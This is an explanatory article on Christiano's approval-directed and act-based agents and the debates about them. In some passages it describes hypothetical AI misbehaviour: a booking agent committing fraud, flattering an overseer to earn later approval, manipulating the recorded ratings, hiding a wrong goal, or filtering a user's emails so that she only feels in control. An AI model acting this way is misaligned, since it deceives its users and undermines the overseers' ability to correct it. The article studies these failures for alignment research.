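# Act-based and approval-directed AI agents

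## Judging actions instead of outcomes

An approval-directed agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action if that person thought it over, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to get AI systems to do what people want), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to the goal-directed agent, which chooses actions for their expected outcomes. Approval-directed agents are a type of act-based agent, which serves a person's preferences about what the agent does now and has no long-term goal.

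In this field, an agent is any system that repeatedly takes in observations and acts on them. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network in current systems, that turns those observations into the next action. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce a policy. The agent tries actions and receives numbers called rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward often comes long after the action. For example, an algorithm that trains a chess program may credit an opening move with a win forty moves later, so the program learns to choose moves that help it win much later in the game.

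The overseer is the person, group or system whose judgement of actions the agent follows. Approval means the overseer's rating of a single action. An outcome reward, by contrast, is a training signal computed from what happened after the agent acted.

### Booking a trip in two ways

Suppose a woman has to be in Lisbon for a conference on Tuesday morning and asks a software agent to book her trip. If the agent is goal-directed, she gives it a target, such as "in Lisbon by nine on Tuesday, as cheaply as possible", and it searches for steps that achieve it. A weak search finds a cheap flight. A strong search also finds options she never thought to rule out, such as falsely declaring that she is a student, or cancelling her Monday meeting so that she can take a cheaper flight. These options score well because the target covers only arrival time and price. She can add terms for honesty and her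 calendar, but the agent will then exploit whatever she has still left out.

An approval-directed agent handles the same task one step at a time. It could open an airline's page, sort the flights by price, hold a seat, or write to ask whether she minds a night in Madrid airport. It estimates how she would rate each step and takes the one with the highest estimate. Ticking the student box gets a low estimate because she would consider it fraudulent, so nobody has to write a rule about student fares. The agent still uses her request as evidence of which steps she would rate highly.

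Outcomes still matter, because the traveller cares about reaching Lisbon and will rate a step partly by where she thinks it leads. But a goal-directed agent chooses using its own forecast of the consequences, whereas an approval-directed agent uses hers, or its best guess at hers.

The two designs behave differently when the agent can see something the user cannot. If an odd-looking route is the best one, but she would not recognise this even after long thought, the goal-directed agent books it and the approval-directed agent does not. Relying on her approval therefore rules out some good itineraries as well as clever frauds.

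### Hugh and Arthur

Christiano set out the idea in his essay *Approval directed agents* (1 December 2014), which describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. At each step, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The rating is an expected one because Arthur may be unsure what Hugh would say and has to average over the possibilities. It is also hypothetical, because Hugh ordinarily never sees the action and Arthur has to predict what he would have said.

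Arthur chooses the action with the highest rating from Hugh, so "get a high rating from Hugh" is a goal in a limited sense. But as Christiano defined the procedure, Arthur compares only the ratings of the actions currently available, not any later ratings. By contrast, an agent that wanted as much approval as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to flatter Hugh today so that he rates more generously tomorrow. It is hard to say whether a real system would keep to Christiano's definition.

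This arrangement limits how well Arthur can act. In Christiano's chess example, Arthur makes moves that Hugh would think are good, whereas an optimal player makes moves that are actually good. Arthur acts only on what looks good to both himself and Hugh, so his decisions are only as good as the weaker of the two can judge. This raises the question of why Hugh would want an Arthur at all. A reader responding to Christiano's *Recent AI safety work* raised a version of this question by asking how Arthur differs from an upload, a digital copy of Hugh's mind.

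Hugh takes part only hypothetically, so any number of Arthurs can use predictions of his ratings, and nobody needs to copy his mind if those predictions are good enough. The imagined Hugh can also be a much better judge than the real one. He can spend hours on a decision that the real Hugh would have to make in seconds, with powerful computers and a staff of assistants to help him. He can also judge smaller steps, such as a chess program's choices about which lines of play to explore rather than its final move. Christiano argued that if Arthur makes billions of small decisions a second, and Hugh (hypothetically) thinks in depth about each, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh. The proposal depends heavily on this claim, which the 2014 essay supports by argument alone.

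### Why avoid long-run goals

Christiano had two main complaints about goals: they are hard to specify, and mistakes in them are hard to undo.

A goal for a very capable agent is hard to specify because it has to rank whole futures, including ones unlike anything people have experienced. One response, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, is to describe a way of working out what is good instead of specifying the goal's content. Christiano thought this was the most credible kind of proposal for giving a powerful agent a goal, but too demanding for systems that anyone would build soon, because an overseer who evaluates outcomes directly must be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. If Hugh evaluates actions instead, he can start by judging whether Arthur's next step is sensible, and the two can become more capable together.

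About a year later, Christiano returned to the comparison between two kinds of agent in *Abstract approval-direction*. The first maximizes the extent to which its operator would, upon reflection, consider an action good. The second maximizes a utility function that its designers must formulate, which is a numerical score for how good a state of the world is. He noted that a formal version of the first agent still needs definitions of "the operator" and "upon reflection". Approval-direction therefore still leaves a specification problem, though the hope is that it is smaller and more tolerant of errors.

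The second complaint is that a wrong goal can become locked in. The agent has no reason of its own to correct it, because a different goal would be worse by the standard of its current one. If the agent is sufficiently capable, the mistake could be very hard to fix. Christiano had the same worry about other things designers might settle too early, such as the agent's decision theory (its rule for choosing under uncertainty), its prior probabilities, or its way of handling infinite quantities. Designers of an approval-directed agent have to settle much less in advance. When something unforeseen happens, the agent does whatever Hugh would most approve of, which can include repairing its own reasoning or replacing its overseer with a better one.

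Christiano also expected the two designs to fail differently. An agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its user and has a motive to hide this. If a bored Hugh rates actions carelessly, Christiano expected the resulting agent to be listless, and he expected people to notice. This is an early form of the argument that the design is corrigible, meaning that the agent tends to accept correction, keep the overseer informed and leave the overseer in control.

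Christiano called the details in the essay illustrative at best, and listed three large concerns. The first was whether an approval-directed agent would be about as useful as a goal-directed one, or whether that would take an extremely powerful overseer. The second was whether designers could define approval by examples, or whether the agent would already have to share concepts with them. The third was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour re-emerging inside it. He was cautiously optimistic about the first two. He thought the third was probably the most important, and guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

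### The act-based family

In a later essay, *Act based agents*, Christiano grouped approval-direction with two neighbouring proposals under a name that he credited to Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk. The family has three members:

- An approval-directed agent takes the action that the user would most approve of.
- An imitation learner takes the action that the user would tell it to take.
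- A narrow value learner takes the action that the user would prefer it to take, judging by what the user is currently trying to do.

For the traveller to Lisbon, these would often lead to the same booking. All three depend on her short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what she wants done next as a means to her other ends, and none requires a theory of what she wants from life.

Act-based agents are best understood as a group of designs without a sharp boundary because, as Christiano acknowledged, it is unclear where the short term ends. Someone watching a machine play chess may think that castling looks best, but she may also want to keep her bishop, to win the game, to have people respect her research team because its program won, or to live a fulfilling life. She can also have preferences about the individual steps of thought that produce the move. Act-based agents sit near the short-term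 end of this range, and traditional rational agents sit towards the long-term end. Christiano said he did not know exactly which difference along the range matters, or at what distance errors start to become dangerous.

### Narrow and ambitious alignment

The same contrast appears in what an AI system has to learn about people. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano described two extremes of the effort to build a system that "learns what I want".

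At the ambitious extreme, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes so thoroughly that it could carry on without her if she died tomorrow, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would have wanted. Over months and years, it might pursue quite different subgoals from hers because it judges that they serve her real ends better. At the narrow extreme, the system learns what she is trying to do at present, such as arranging an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing one bug without introducing others. It may correct mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes, but it does not set off in a radically different direction on her behalf.

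Ambitious learning is difficult even for simple questions. People give inconsistent answers about how to balance their own welfare against other people's, and Christiano doubted that a single "what I want" exists in many such cases. The system would also have to extend those answers to population ethics (how to weigh the creation of new lives), to which creatures matter, and to technologies nobody has foreseen. Christiano thought it was unclear how to solve these problems even with unlimited computing power.

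Act-based designs are narrow in this sense. Arthur can help with the Lisbon trip without having a view on population ethics. If a question of that kind ever bears on an action, Hugh can think about it then.

The obvious objection is that narrow help is not enough. A sufficiently capable machine could make much better long-term plans than any human, and people will eventually want the benefit of them. Christiano offered a partial reply. Some short-term human goals are very general, such as staying in effective control of AI systems, acquiring resources, and understanding the world and one's own wishes better. A system that learned these goals robustly could apply all its abilities to them, and people would keep control of what it gained. It could also help people deliberate with fewer errors, so that they answer the big questions better themselves. People who work with good assistants may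 also be able to form plans far beyond what they could manage alone. All of this requires the system to learn a concept like "meaningful control" well enough to apply it in new situations. Christiano accepted this, but thought it more tractable than learning the whole of human value.

Writers use "narrow value learning" in more than one way. *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to carry over to new circumstances, and counts imitation as its simplest form. Christiano instead treats imitation learners and narrow value learners as separate kinds of act-based agent, because only the narrow value learner has to infer the user's instrumental aims.

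### From 2014 to 2026

In his 2014 essay, Christiano doubted that approval-directed agents could be built by black-box search, in which a training process tries out candidate agents and selects them by their behaviour, with little insight into their workings. He changed his mind within a couple of years, and wrote in a later note that powerful search, or gradient descent (the method that trains neural networks), could probably produce such agents. This matters because developers build today's systems with gradient descent.

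Christiano (2018) later reprinted the essay in *Iterated Amplification*, a series of posts that began to appear on 29 October 2018. He placed it under the heading "Basic intuition", before the posts that describe the scheme itself. According to the LessWrong forum's entry *Iterated Amplification*, the scheme starts from weak but aligned AI systems and uses each one to build a slightly smarter successor that is still aligned. This might provide approval-directed agents with overseers who could keep pace with them.

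In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that rewards each action immediately. The reward is based on a rating that includes the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, tried to separate the original intuition behind approval-direction from iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). He wrote in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that he had never believed IDA's algorithms would work very well, but that approval-direction might still have merit. His example was a person who takes pride in being honest because someone he admires prizes honesty, and who therefore dislikes the thought of winning that person's approval by a trick. Byrnes offered this as evidence that a capable mind can work in something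 like the approval-directed way, but said he did not yet know whether it could lead to a plan for building safe AI.

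## How the agent chooses and how the overseer should rate

Arthur takes the action a that maximizes the expected rating, E[rating(a)], which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. If Arthur assigns a 70% probability to Hugh rating an action 0.9 and a 30% probability to Hugh rating it 0.4, the expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

A goal-directed agent typically maximizes expected utility instead. Its utility function U scores outcomes, and it takes the action a that maximizes E[U(outcome) | a], the average utility of the outcomes that might follow a. Both agents choose the action with the highest average, but the goal-directed agent needs a model of what each action leads to and a utility function that covers every outcome it might bring about, while Arthur needs a model of how Hugh judges actions.

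Arthur's model of Hugh can be crude. An approval-directed agent does not have to simulate a person, according to a reply to a question about uploads in the discussion of *Recent AI safety work*. Christiano thought even a weak reasoner could learn rough generalizations, for example that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. He saw one practical disadvantage, that there is far more data about what leads to what than about what a user approves of.

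### Predicting a rating that nobody gives

In *Approval directed agents*, Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so Christiano could even allow him the benefit of hindsight. But a system cannot easily learn to predict a rating that never happens, so Christiano proposed having Hugh actually rate an action occasionally.

He described this in two essays on Arbital, a website that also hosted *Approval directed agents*. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, a machine answers questions on a person's behalf. It asks for the person's help 1% of the time and otherwise predicts what the person would have said.

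*Concrete approval-directed agents* applies the idea to actions, using two learning algorithms, A and B. A proposes an action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. The other 1% of the time, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B scores 0. If B challenges it, a human operator examines the proposal with help from other approval-directed agents. She scores A +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate. The system then drops the proposal, and A proposes another.

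Rounds without a score do not count as labelled training data, so A learns to propose whatever would score best if the operator reviewed it. This makes "if Hugh considered it" a condition that is sometimes met. Christiano emphasised that programmers could write this code with the methods of the time, though he did not expect it to perform well in most domains.

The occasional checks are informative only if they resemble the cases that go unchecked. Christiano's first design for the question-answering machine failed because it trained the predictor on random questions, and nearly all random strings of text are gibberish. A predictor could get 99.999% of them right and still be wrong about every question that anyone wanted to ask. He fixed this by drawing the training questions from the predictor's own forecast of the questions it would face.

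### Three ways to specify approval

A programmer still has to tell the machine what "Hugh's rating" refers to. Christiano considered three kinds of machine, which differ in how many concepts they share with their builders.

A system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language is the easiest to work with. The programmer describes a situation in which Hugh understands the circumstances and has a few hours to rate how good action a is from 0 to 1, then asks what rating he would give. The program repeats the question for every available action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. To switch to a more capable overseer, the programmer only has to describe someone else in the question.

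This works only as far as the machine understands the words as the programmer does. "Understood the situation" could mean that Hugh has read a one-line summary or that he has spent an hour with the raw data, and he might give different ratings in the two cases. Christiano expected real machines to share some but not all human concepts, and hoped that approval-directed decisions would tolerate some imprecision. Another problem is that a program can get a rating for each of ten flights but not for every email it could write.

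At the other extreme is a system that assigns probabilities only to exact mathematical statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x". The programmer then needs a mathematical object that represents Hugh. One approach is to look for the shortest computer program that reproduces his behaviour. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) pointed out that if the universe itself has a short description, the best specification of a person may consist of that description, which would tell the programmer nothing about the person alone. He saw a similar hazard if a far more powerful agent is simulating the person.

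The programmer also needs a mathematical definition of "considered it at length". Christiano tries to provide one in *Implementing our considered judgment* by imagining a person who has a few days to answer a question and an oracle, J, that instantly answers any other question. If the person's answers, reached with J's help, always match J's own, further thought changes nothing, and Christiano said that J then reflects the person's considered judgement. For example, someone who wants to know whether White can win from a chess position can ask J about each position that White could reach in one move. If J is right about those, the person will be right about the original position.

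Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be partly random, but not that the answers are any good. Christiano imagined an answer that spreads like a virus, because whoever reads it gives the same answer to whatever question they are working on. An oracle that always returned this answer would meet the definition perfectly. He thought such an extreme case unlikely, but found harmful answers more plausible when questions depend on each other in circles. He also noted that a four-year-old with an oracle like J would probably still have poor views on political economy, so the definition needs a person who already knows how to use it well. *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a related construction, in which a person consults a machine that imitates a person consulting such a machine, and so on. Christiano called it his best precise model of enlightened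 judgement, but also "pretty problematic".

Christiano was least comfortable with the remaining kind of machine, which learns only from labelled examples. Arthur sees some actions that Hugh has rated and predicts the ratings of new ones. At each step he takes the action with the highest predicted rating and records what he observes next. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including ones Arthur did not take.

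On a small scale this is ordinary machine learning. Christiano had recently written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model's predictions to choose a method, and requested more labels from him when a prediction was uncertain.

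The examples Arthur learns from do not determine what he takes "approval" to mean. If he is clever, he eventually learns that it means whatever number ends up in the record, which matches Hugh's judgement only while Hugh enters it. If Arthur expects someone else to enter ratings later, that expectation can influence him before the ratings arrive. Christiano thought the idea promising but would not have used it where the stakes were high. He did think that Arthur would make no effort to manipulate the ratings, a claim that a later section examines. The weaknesses of this case matter more in practice than those of the other two, because Christiano later came to think that it was the closest of the three to systems trained by gradient descent.

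### The bridge

Even if Arthur predicts Hugh perfectly, Hugh still has to decide what ratings to give. Christiano's basic advice was to rate one action above another if Hugh expects it to have better consequences. When Arthur knows exactly what Hugh will say, only the order of the ratings matters, so Hugh can give 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, and Arthur will do what Hugh would have told him to do.

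Usually, though, Arthur is unsure what Hugh would say, and then the sizes of the ratings matter too. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. He also thinks that Hugh knows for certain whether it will.

Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other. Crossing then gets a 1 if the bridge is sound and a 0 if it is about to collapse. The expected rating is 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so Arthur crosses, though a sensible person would wait. Under this way of rating, Arthur always takes the action most likely to be best, however bad the result if he is wrong.

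Christiano proposed two remedies. In the first, Hugh rates actions by what Arthur could know at the time. Even if Hugh knows that the bridge is sound, he rates crossing highly only if Arthur knows it too. In the second, the ratings reflect the stakes, so a collapse lowers the rating a lot and needless caution lowers it only a little. The table shows both remedies with illustrative ratings.

| How Hugh rates | Action | Rating if the bridge holds (99%) | Rating if it collapses (1%) | Expected rating |
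|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 for the best action given what Arthur knows | Cross | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| By the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Wait | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Arthur waits under either remedy, but the remedies differ in who weighs the risk. When Hugh rates by what Arthur knows, Hugh weighs the risk, so he has to know how likely Arthur thinks a collapse is. If Hugh does not realise that Arthur has read a recent inspection report, he will penalise a reasonable crossing. When Hugh rates by the stakes, Arthur weighs the risk using his own estimate of the probability. With the numbers in the table, a collapse counts as 200 times as bad as an unnecessary wait, so Arthur crosses only if he thinks the chance of collapse is below 0.5%.

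Rating by the stakes instead requires Hugh to give precise numbers. The difference between a safe crossing and a needless wait is only 0.005, which he cannot express if he rates to the nearest hundredth. If he rounded the rating for waiting down to 0.99, Arthur would have no reason to prefer waiting to crossing. Hugh might do better to compare the two actions directly and say how much better one is than the other.

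Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities he was considering. Hugh might understand this better if he had extra time and resources to study Arthur's reasoning, or if he approved only of changes to Arthur's thinking that a person can follow.

Christiano also suggested that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the top rating to consulting the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Arthur cannot tell whether he really knows or is mistakenly confident. If he asks only when he feels unsure, he will fail to ask when he is confident but wrong.

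### Newcomb's problem

Everyone agrees on how to calculate expected value in the bridge example. Philosophers disagree on how to do it in some unusual situations, and in those it matters whether Arthur or Hugh does the calculation.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1 million in the opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. Suppose its forecasts are right 90% of the time.

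In evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) gives the theory the slogan "Choose the action with the best news value." If the agent takes only the opaque box, there is a 90% chance that the predictor foresaw this and the box contains a million dollars, so the expected payoff is $900,000. If the agent takes both boxes, the chance that the opaque box is full is only 10%, and the expected payoff is $101,000. An agent following the theory therefore takes one box.

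Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it causes. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so under this theory the agent should take both boxes.

The debate between the two theories is not settled. *Extracting money from causal decision theorists* describes causal decision theory as probably the most popular view, but presents a new argument against it, using scenarios in which an agent who follows the theory voluntarily loses money. Philosophers call a problem Newcomb-like when the two theories disagree on it, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the term this way.

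### Whose decision theory governs

Caspar Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked how an approval-directed agent would act in these problems. He thought causal and evidential decision theory probably agree in most situations, but that AI might make the exceptions more common. Software often runs in many copies, and someone with a copy of a program can quite easily set up a Newcomb-like problem for it.

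In Oesterheld's model, the agent takes an action, and the overseer then scores it by estimating how good the world is according to the designer's utility function. The overseer knows everything the agent knows, and possibly more. The agent needs a decision theory to work out which action will get the highest score, and the overseer needs one to work out how much utility to credit to the action. In either case, an evidential calculation conditions on the fact that the agent took action a, while a causal one conditions on do(a), the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for, roughly, an outside intervention that sets the action to a.

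If the agent and the overseer use different decision theories, the result depends on what the overseer sees before she gives the score. Oesterheld compared two versions of Newcomb's problem. In one, the overseer sees how much money the agent got. In the other, she knows only which boxes the agent took.

| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
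|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Takes both | Takes both |
| Causal | Evidential | Takes both | Takes one |
| Evidential | Causal | Takes one | Takes both |
| Evidential | Evidential | Takes one | Takes one |

When the overseer sees the money, the agent's theory determines its choice. Once she has counted a million dollars, how the agent got it doesn't affect her estimate, so she gives the same score under either theory. To find the choice that will lead to a good score, the agent therefore has to work out which choice will lead to more money, and it uses its own theory to do that.

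When the overseer sees only the agent's choice, her decision theory determines what the agent chooses. If she is an evidential theorist and scores by expected dollars, she gives 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. The agent's choice causes the score, so even an agent that uses causal decision theory will take one box. If she is a causal theorist, she gives 1,000 more for taking both boxes, and even an evidential agent will take both.

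Oesterheld's proof relies on the law of total expectation. An agent that averages over everything a better-informed person might estimate gets its own estimate, because it cannot expect new evidence to move its opinion in a particular direction. The same law explains why rating by the stakes works at the bridge. Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold and Arthur does not, but if Hugh's ratings measure how good the result is, Arthur's average of them equals his own expected value for crossing. The average misleads Arthur if Hugh instead rates the best action 1 and the rest 0, because those ratings do not measure how good the result is.

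If an overseer who believes in causal decision theory sees only that the agent took both boxes, she thinks it probably got only $1,000, because the predictor is reliable. But if she scores the agent by that estimate, she trains it to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To train it to take both, she has to give scores that she knows are inaccurate estimates of what it earned. Her ratings work as instructions as well as measurements, as Hugh's do at the bridge.

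The proof covers a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world. Oesterheld left open whether the result extends to sequences of decisions, and which decision theory, if any, describes existing reinforcement learning systems. He also considered only the two extremes, but a real overseer might base its rating on both the action and some of its results. For that mixed case, he advised designers to ensure that the agent and the overseer use the same decision theory.

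The result refines Christiano's claim that designers need not settle an approval-directed agent's decision theory in advance. According to Oesterheld, the claim holds if the overseer scores an action before observing anything new about the world. Oesterheld noted that Christiano seems to have considered this essential to the design, since one of his comments suggests that the overseer should look only at the action. But scores given without seeing results are less accurate, and the agent may learn more slowly. The restriction also conflicts with the suggestion that the imagined Hugh could have the benefit of hindsight, because if Hugh rates an action after seeing how it turned out, the choice again depends on Arthur's own decision theory.

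## Which judgement counts as approval

The choice rule takes Hugh's rating as given, but "what Hugh thinks of an action" can mean whether he would do the same himself, how highly he would rate it, or how well it serves his goals. His judgement may also change as he thinks for longer.

### Three ways to stack blocks

Christiano's essay *Against mimicry* describes a person training a robot to stack blocks. She succeeds in 95% of her attempts, taking about three seconds each time. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after she adds the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but its failures can look almost exactly like hers.

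An imitation learner learns from records of her behaviour and outputs its prediction of what she would do. Christiano imagines her operating the robot by remote control to make sense of what she would do in its place. An advantage of imitation is that a perfect copy never does anything she wouldn't do, so it would not plot to take over the world unless she would. But this robot can't copy her successes, and by many natural measures its best imitation of her is to fail every time. If it always fails, it does the same as her in 5% of trials, whereas if it always stacks slowly, it never does the same as her. Failing every time is also the better imitation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If the robot always fails, the divergence from its behaviour to hers is ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If it ever stacks slowly, the divergence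 is infinite, because she never does.

She could help by stacking slowly herself, to give the robot a success it can copy. According to *Imitation and justification*, it is unclear whether or when this kind of help will be enough, because imitating a person can be harder than solving the problem. In Christiano's extreme example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, so Arthur can move but can't learn to do so by copying Hugh.

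An approval-directed robot learns from its overseer's ratings and takes the action it predicts she would rate highest. It can stack blocks slowly even if she has never done so herself, because she would rate a slow success above a collapse. Its failures come from gaps in her judgement. If she pictures the pile only from the front, she may give a leaning pile the same rating as a straight one.

A narrow value learner can use the same records as the imitation learner, but treats them as evidence of what she is trying to do. It infers that she wants a stack of blocks and finds its own way to build one, so it also stacks slowly. It fails if it infers the wrong aim, for example that speed matters more to her than a standing pile, or that she wants one pile in twenty to fall over. To avoid this, it has to separate her aims from her mistakes. In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano called it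 a tricky philosophical problem to work out what someone would do if she made no mistakes.

*Against mimicry* recommends maximization when direct imitation fails. The robot can maximize an inferred goal, as the narrow value learner does, or a rater's score for its actions, as the approval-directed agent does. Christiano considered this sensible, but a maximizer can find a high-scoring action that no person would have taken, so this approach loses the guarantee that made imitation attractive.

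Researchers still dispute how safe imitation is. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examined six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano made in 2016, and explained why they think each is mistaken. Even if they are right, the robot that always drops its blocks is still useless, though it endangers nobody.

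### From the next move to a good life

The narrow value learner serves what a person is currently trying to do, but she is usually trying to do several things at once. In Christiano's chess example, her preferences can call for different behaviour. If the agent serves her preference for castling, it castles. If it serves her wish to keep the bishop, it may have to do something else, and if it serves her wish to win, it may sacrifice the bishop. An agent working for her team's reputation might look for a famous opponent who is past his best, and one working for her fulfilment might advise her to give up chess research.

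The broader the preference, the more ways the agent has to satisfy it, including ways its user has never thought about. The agent also has less to learn from, because she can rate a hundred chess moves in an afternoon but has only one life to judge. These changes are gradual, and Christiano did not claim to know which of them separates act-based agents from traditional rational ones. An argument that an agent is safe when it chooses a chess move therefore does not show that it is safe when it looks after someone's reputation.

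### What a person says and what she would say

Wei Dai, who had often debated these proposals with Christiano, explained in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019) that by "preferences" Christiano usually means preferences-on-reflection, such as those a person would reach after thinking for a long time with help from AI assistants. Her preferences as elicited are what she would say if someone asked her now. This distinction is separate from the one between short-term and long-term preferences, as the example of the traveller to Lisbon can illustrate.

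| | As elicited | On reflection |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-term** (what the agent should do next) | She says to book the cheapest flight. | After an hour with the airline's record of delays, she would want the direct flight. |
| **Long-term** (how the future should go) | She says she wants to run a laboratory one day. | After years of thought and good advice, she would know what she wants from her working life. |

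An approval-directed agent serves its user's short-term preferences on reflection. If she would prefer a direct flight after thinking it over, the agent books it, or at least tells her why she might want it. According to Wei Dai, most people had come to use "act-based" for any AI designed to satisfy such preferences. He understood the term to have had a simpler meaning originally, an AI that tries to do the same kind of action as a human would, and he thought the term no longer fitted very well.

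A reader of the list illustrated the idea with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. In chess, AlphaZero's policy network suggests a move almost at once, and the program then searches through many possible continuations before it moves. In the reader's comparison, AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win, its short-term preference is the network's first suggestion, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after a very long search. The search gives a better choice of next move because it looks further ahead. Another comment added that a reasonable algorithm, given enough reflection, would judge each move by the true probability of winning after playing it. Short-term preferences on reflection can therefore depend on the distant future.

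One participant in the debate objected that an agent serving people's short-term preferences on reflection should give them sweets and junk food, since people like the taste and avoid them only for long-term reasons. Christiano replied that by "short-term" he meant preferences about what happens in the near future, and that a person would rank these near-term outcomes largely by their later consequences. Someone who cares about her health would therefore, on reflection, not want the sweets now.

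It also matters whose preferences the agent serves. Wei Dai pointed out that a real system would try to satisfy a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and even government agencies, although writers often describe these agents as serving the user. Even if the traveller did not mind claiming a student fare, the company that built the booking agent probably would object.

### How much "short-term" covers

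Wei Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how large a short-term preference can be. Christiano had argued that people with aligned AI systems could find strategies for gaining resources and influence as effective as an unaligned AI's. Wei Dai thought this was in tension with respecting the user's short-term preferences, because people make mistakes, and an agent that respects those mistakes will do worse than one free to plan around them.

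Christiano answered that he did not mean preferences such as "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". He meant something more like making the user money while ensuring she stays in control of the company and its profits. Better still, the agent could "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

Wei Dai replied that this was much broader than anything in Christiano's earlier essays. The narrow value learner in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* schedules an appointment or fixes a bug. Dai suspected that the vagueness of "short-term" let Christiano rely on small tasks when arguing that the design was safe and on broader aims when arguing that it could compete.

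Christiano conceded that he had once used "narrow" where he now said "short-term", but doubted that this hid an important problem. He said that narrow value learning, like imitation and approval-direction, was meant as a training step and not supposed to exceed the overseer's abilities. The AI people eventually used would learn from a much more capable overseer. He also said that wishes such as staying informed and in control make sense only as preferences on reflection, because a user often can't tell whether she is in control.

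The size of an action affects the safety argument too. In *User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice discusses the claim that an approval-directed agent will not brainwash its overseer, because it searches for single actions the overseer would approve of rather than whole sequences. IssaRice notes that this argument seems to depend on what counts as one action, and that Christiano sometimes treats "help me stay in control" as a single action. Carrying out that request could take thousands of steps, which Hugh would not have judged if he approved only the request.

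It is also unclear how well Hugh has to understand what he approves. *Act based agents* describes agents that take an action only if people understand how it helps them. But Wei Dai noted that in Christiano's design with occasional checks, the operator might be able to score a plan reliably with her assistants' help without understanding it herself. He guessed that Christiano had this looser standard in mind, because an agent restricted to plans that people can understand could not match a superhuman strategy.

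Approval-direction was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values, but the wider reading of "short-term" brings part of that problem back. Suppose the agent decides which emails the traveller sees. She may feel in control because she doesn't know what she is missing. To judge whether she really is in control, the agent has to learn how much filtering she would accept on reflection, and when she would say it was making her decisions for her. Nobody has defined that point precisely. "Flexible influence" raises similar questions. The agent could gain influence for her by harming a rival, so it needs to know how much she cares about the rival.

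These are still easier questions than how the whole future should go. Christiano argued in *Abstract approval-direction* that the overseer needs to know only as much as the AI does. Suppose an AI must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the AI, the overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, even though people could find out which one does with enough reflection. Similarly, she can judge as well as the AI could whether an action would reduce the traveller's control, without settling every question about what control is.

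Wei Dai doubted that this would be enough, because the agent also has to learn how a particular person would want to reflect, and to start from an accurate picture of that person. If it gets either wrong, it could serve the preferences of someone who does not exist. Christiano agreed that the AI must be trying to do "the right thing", which nobody has clearly defined, and said this seemed the main way to fail. He thought that defining reflection was a problem for goal-directed agents too. That is a fair reply if the alternative is an agent with a goal for the whole future, but it is weaker if the alternative is an agent that only runs small errands, which has much less need for a theory of reflection.

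### How long the overseer should think

Christiano warned in 2014 against imagining Hugh thinking for as long as possible, even if reflection improves his judgement. Thinking for a very long time, or just finding himself inside a thought experiment, could change Hugh's priorities. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. The agent would then follow a person whose values no longer matched those of the Hugh it was supposed to serve.

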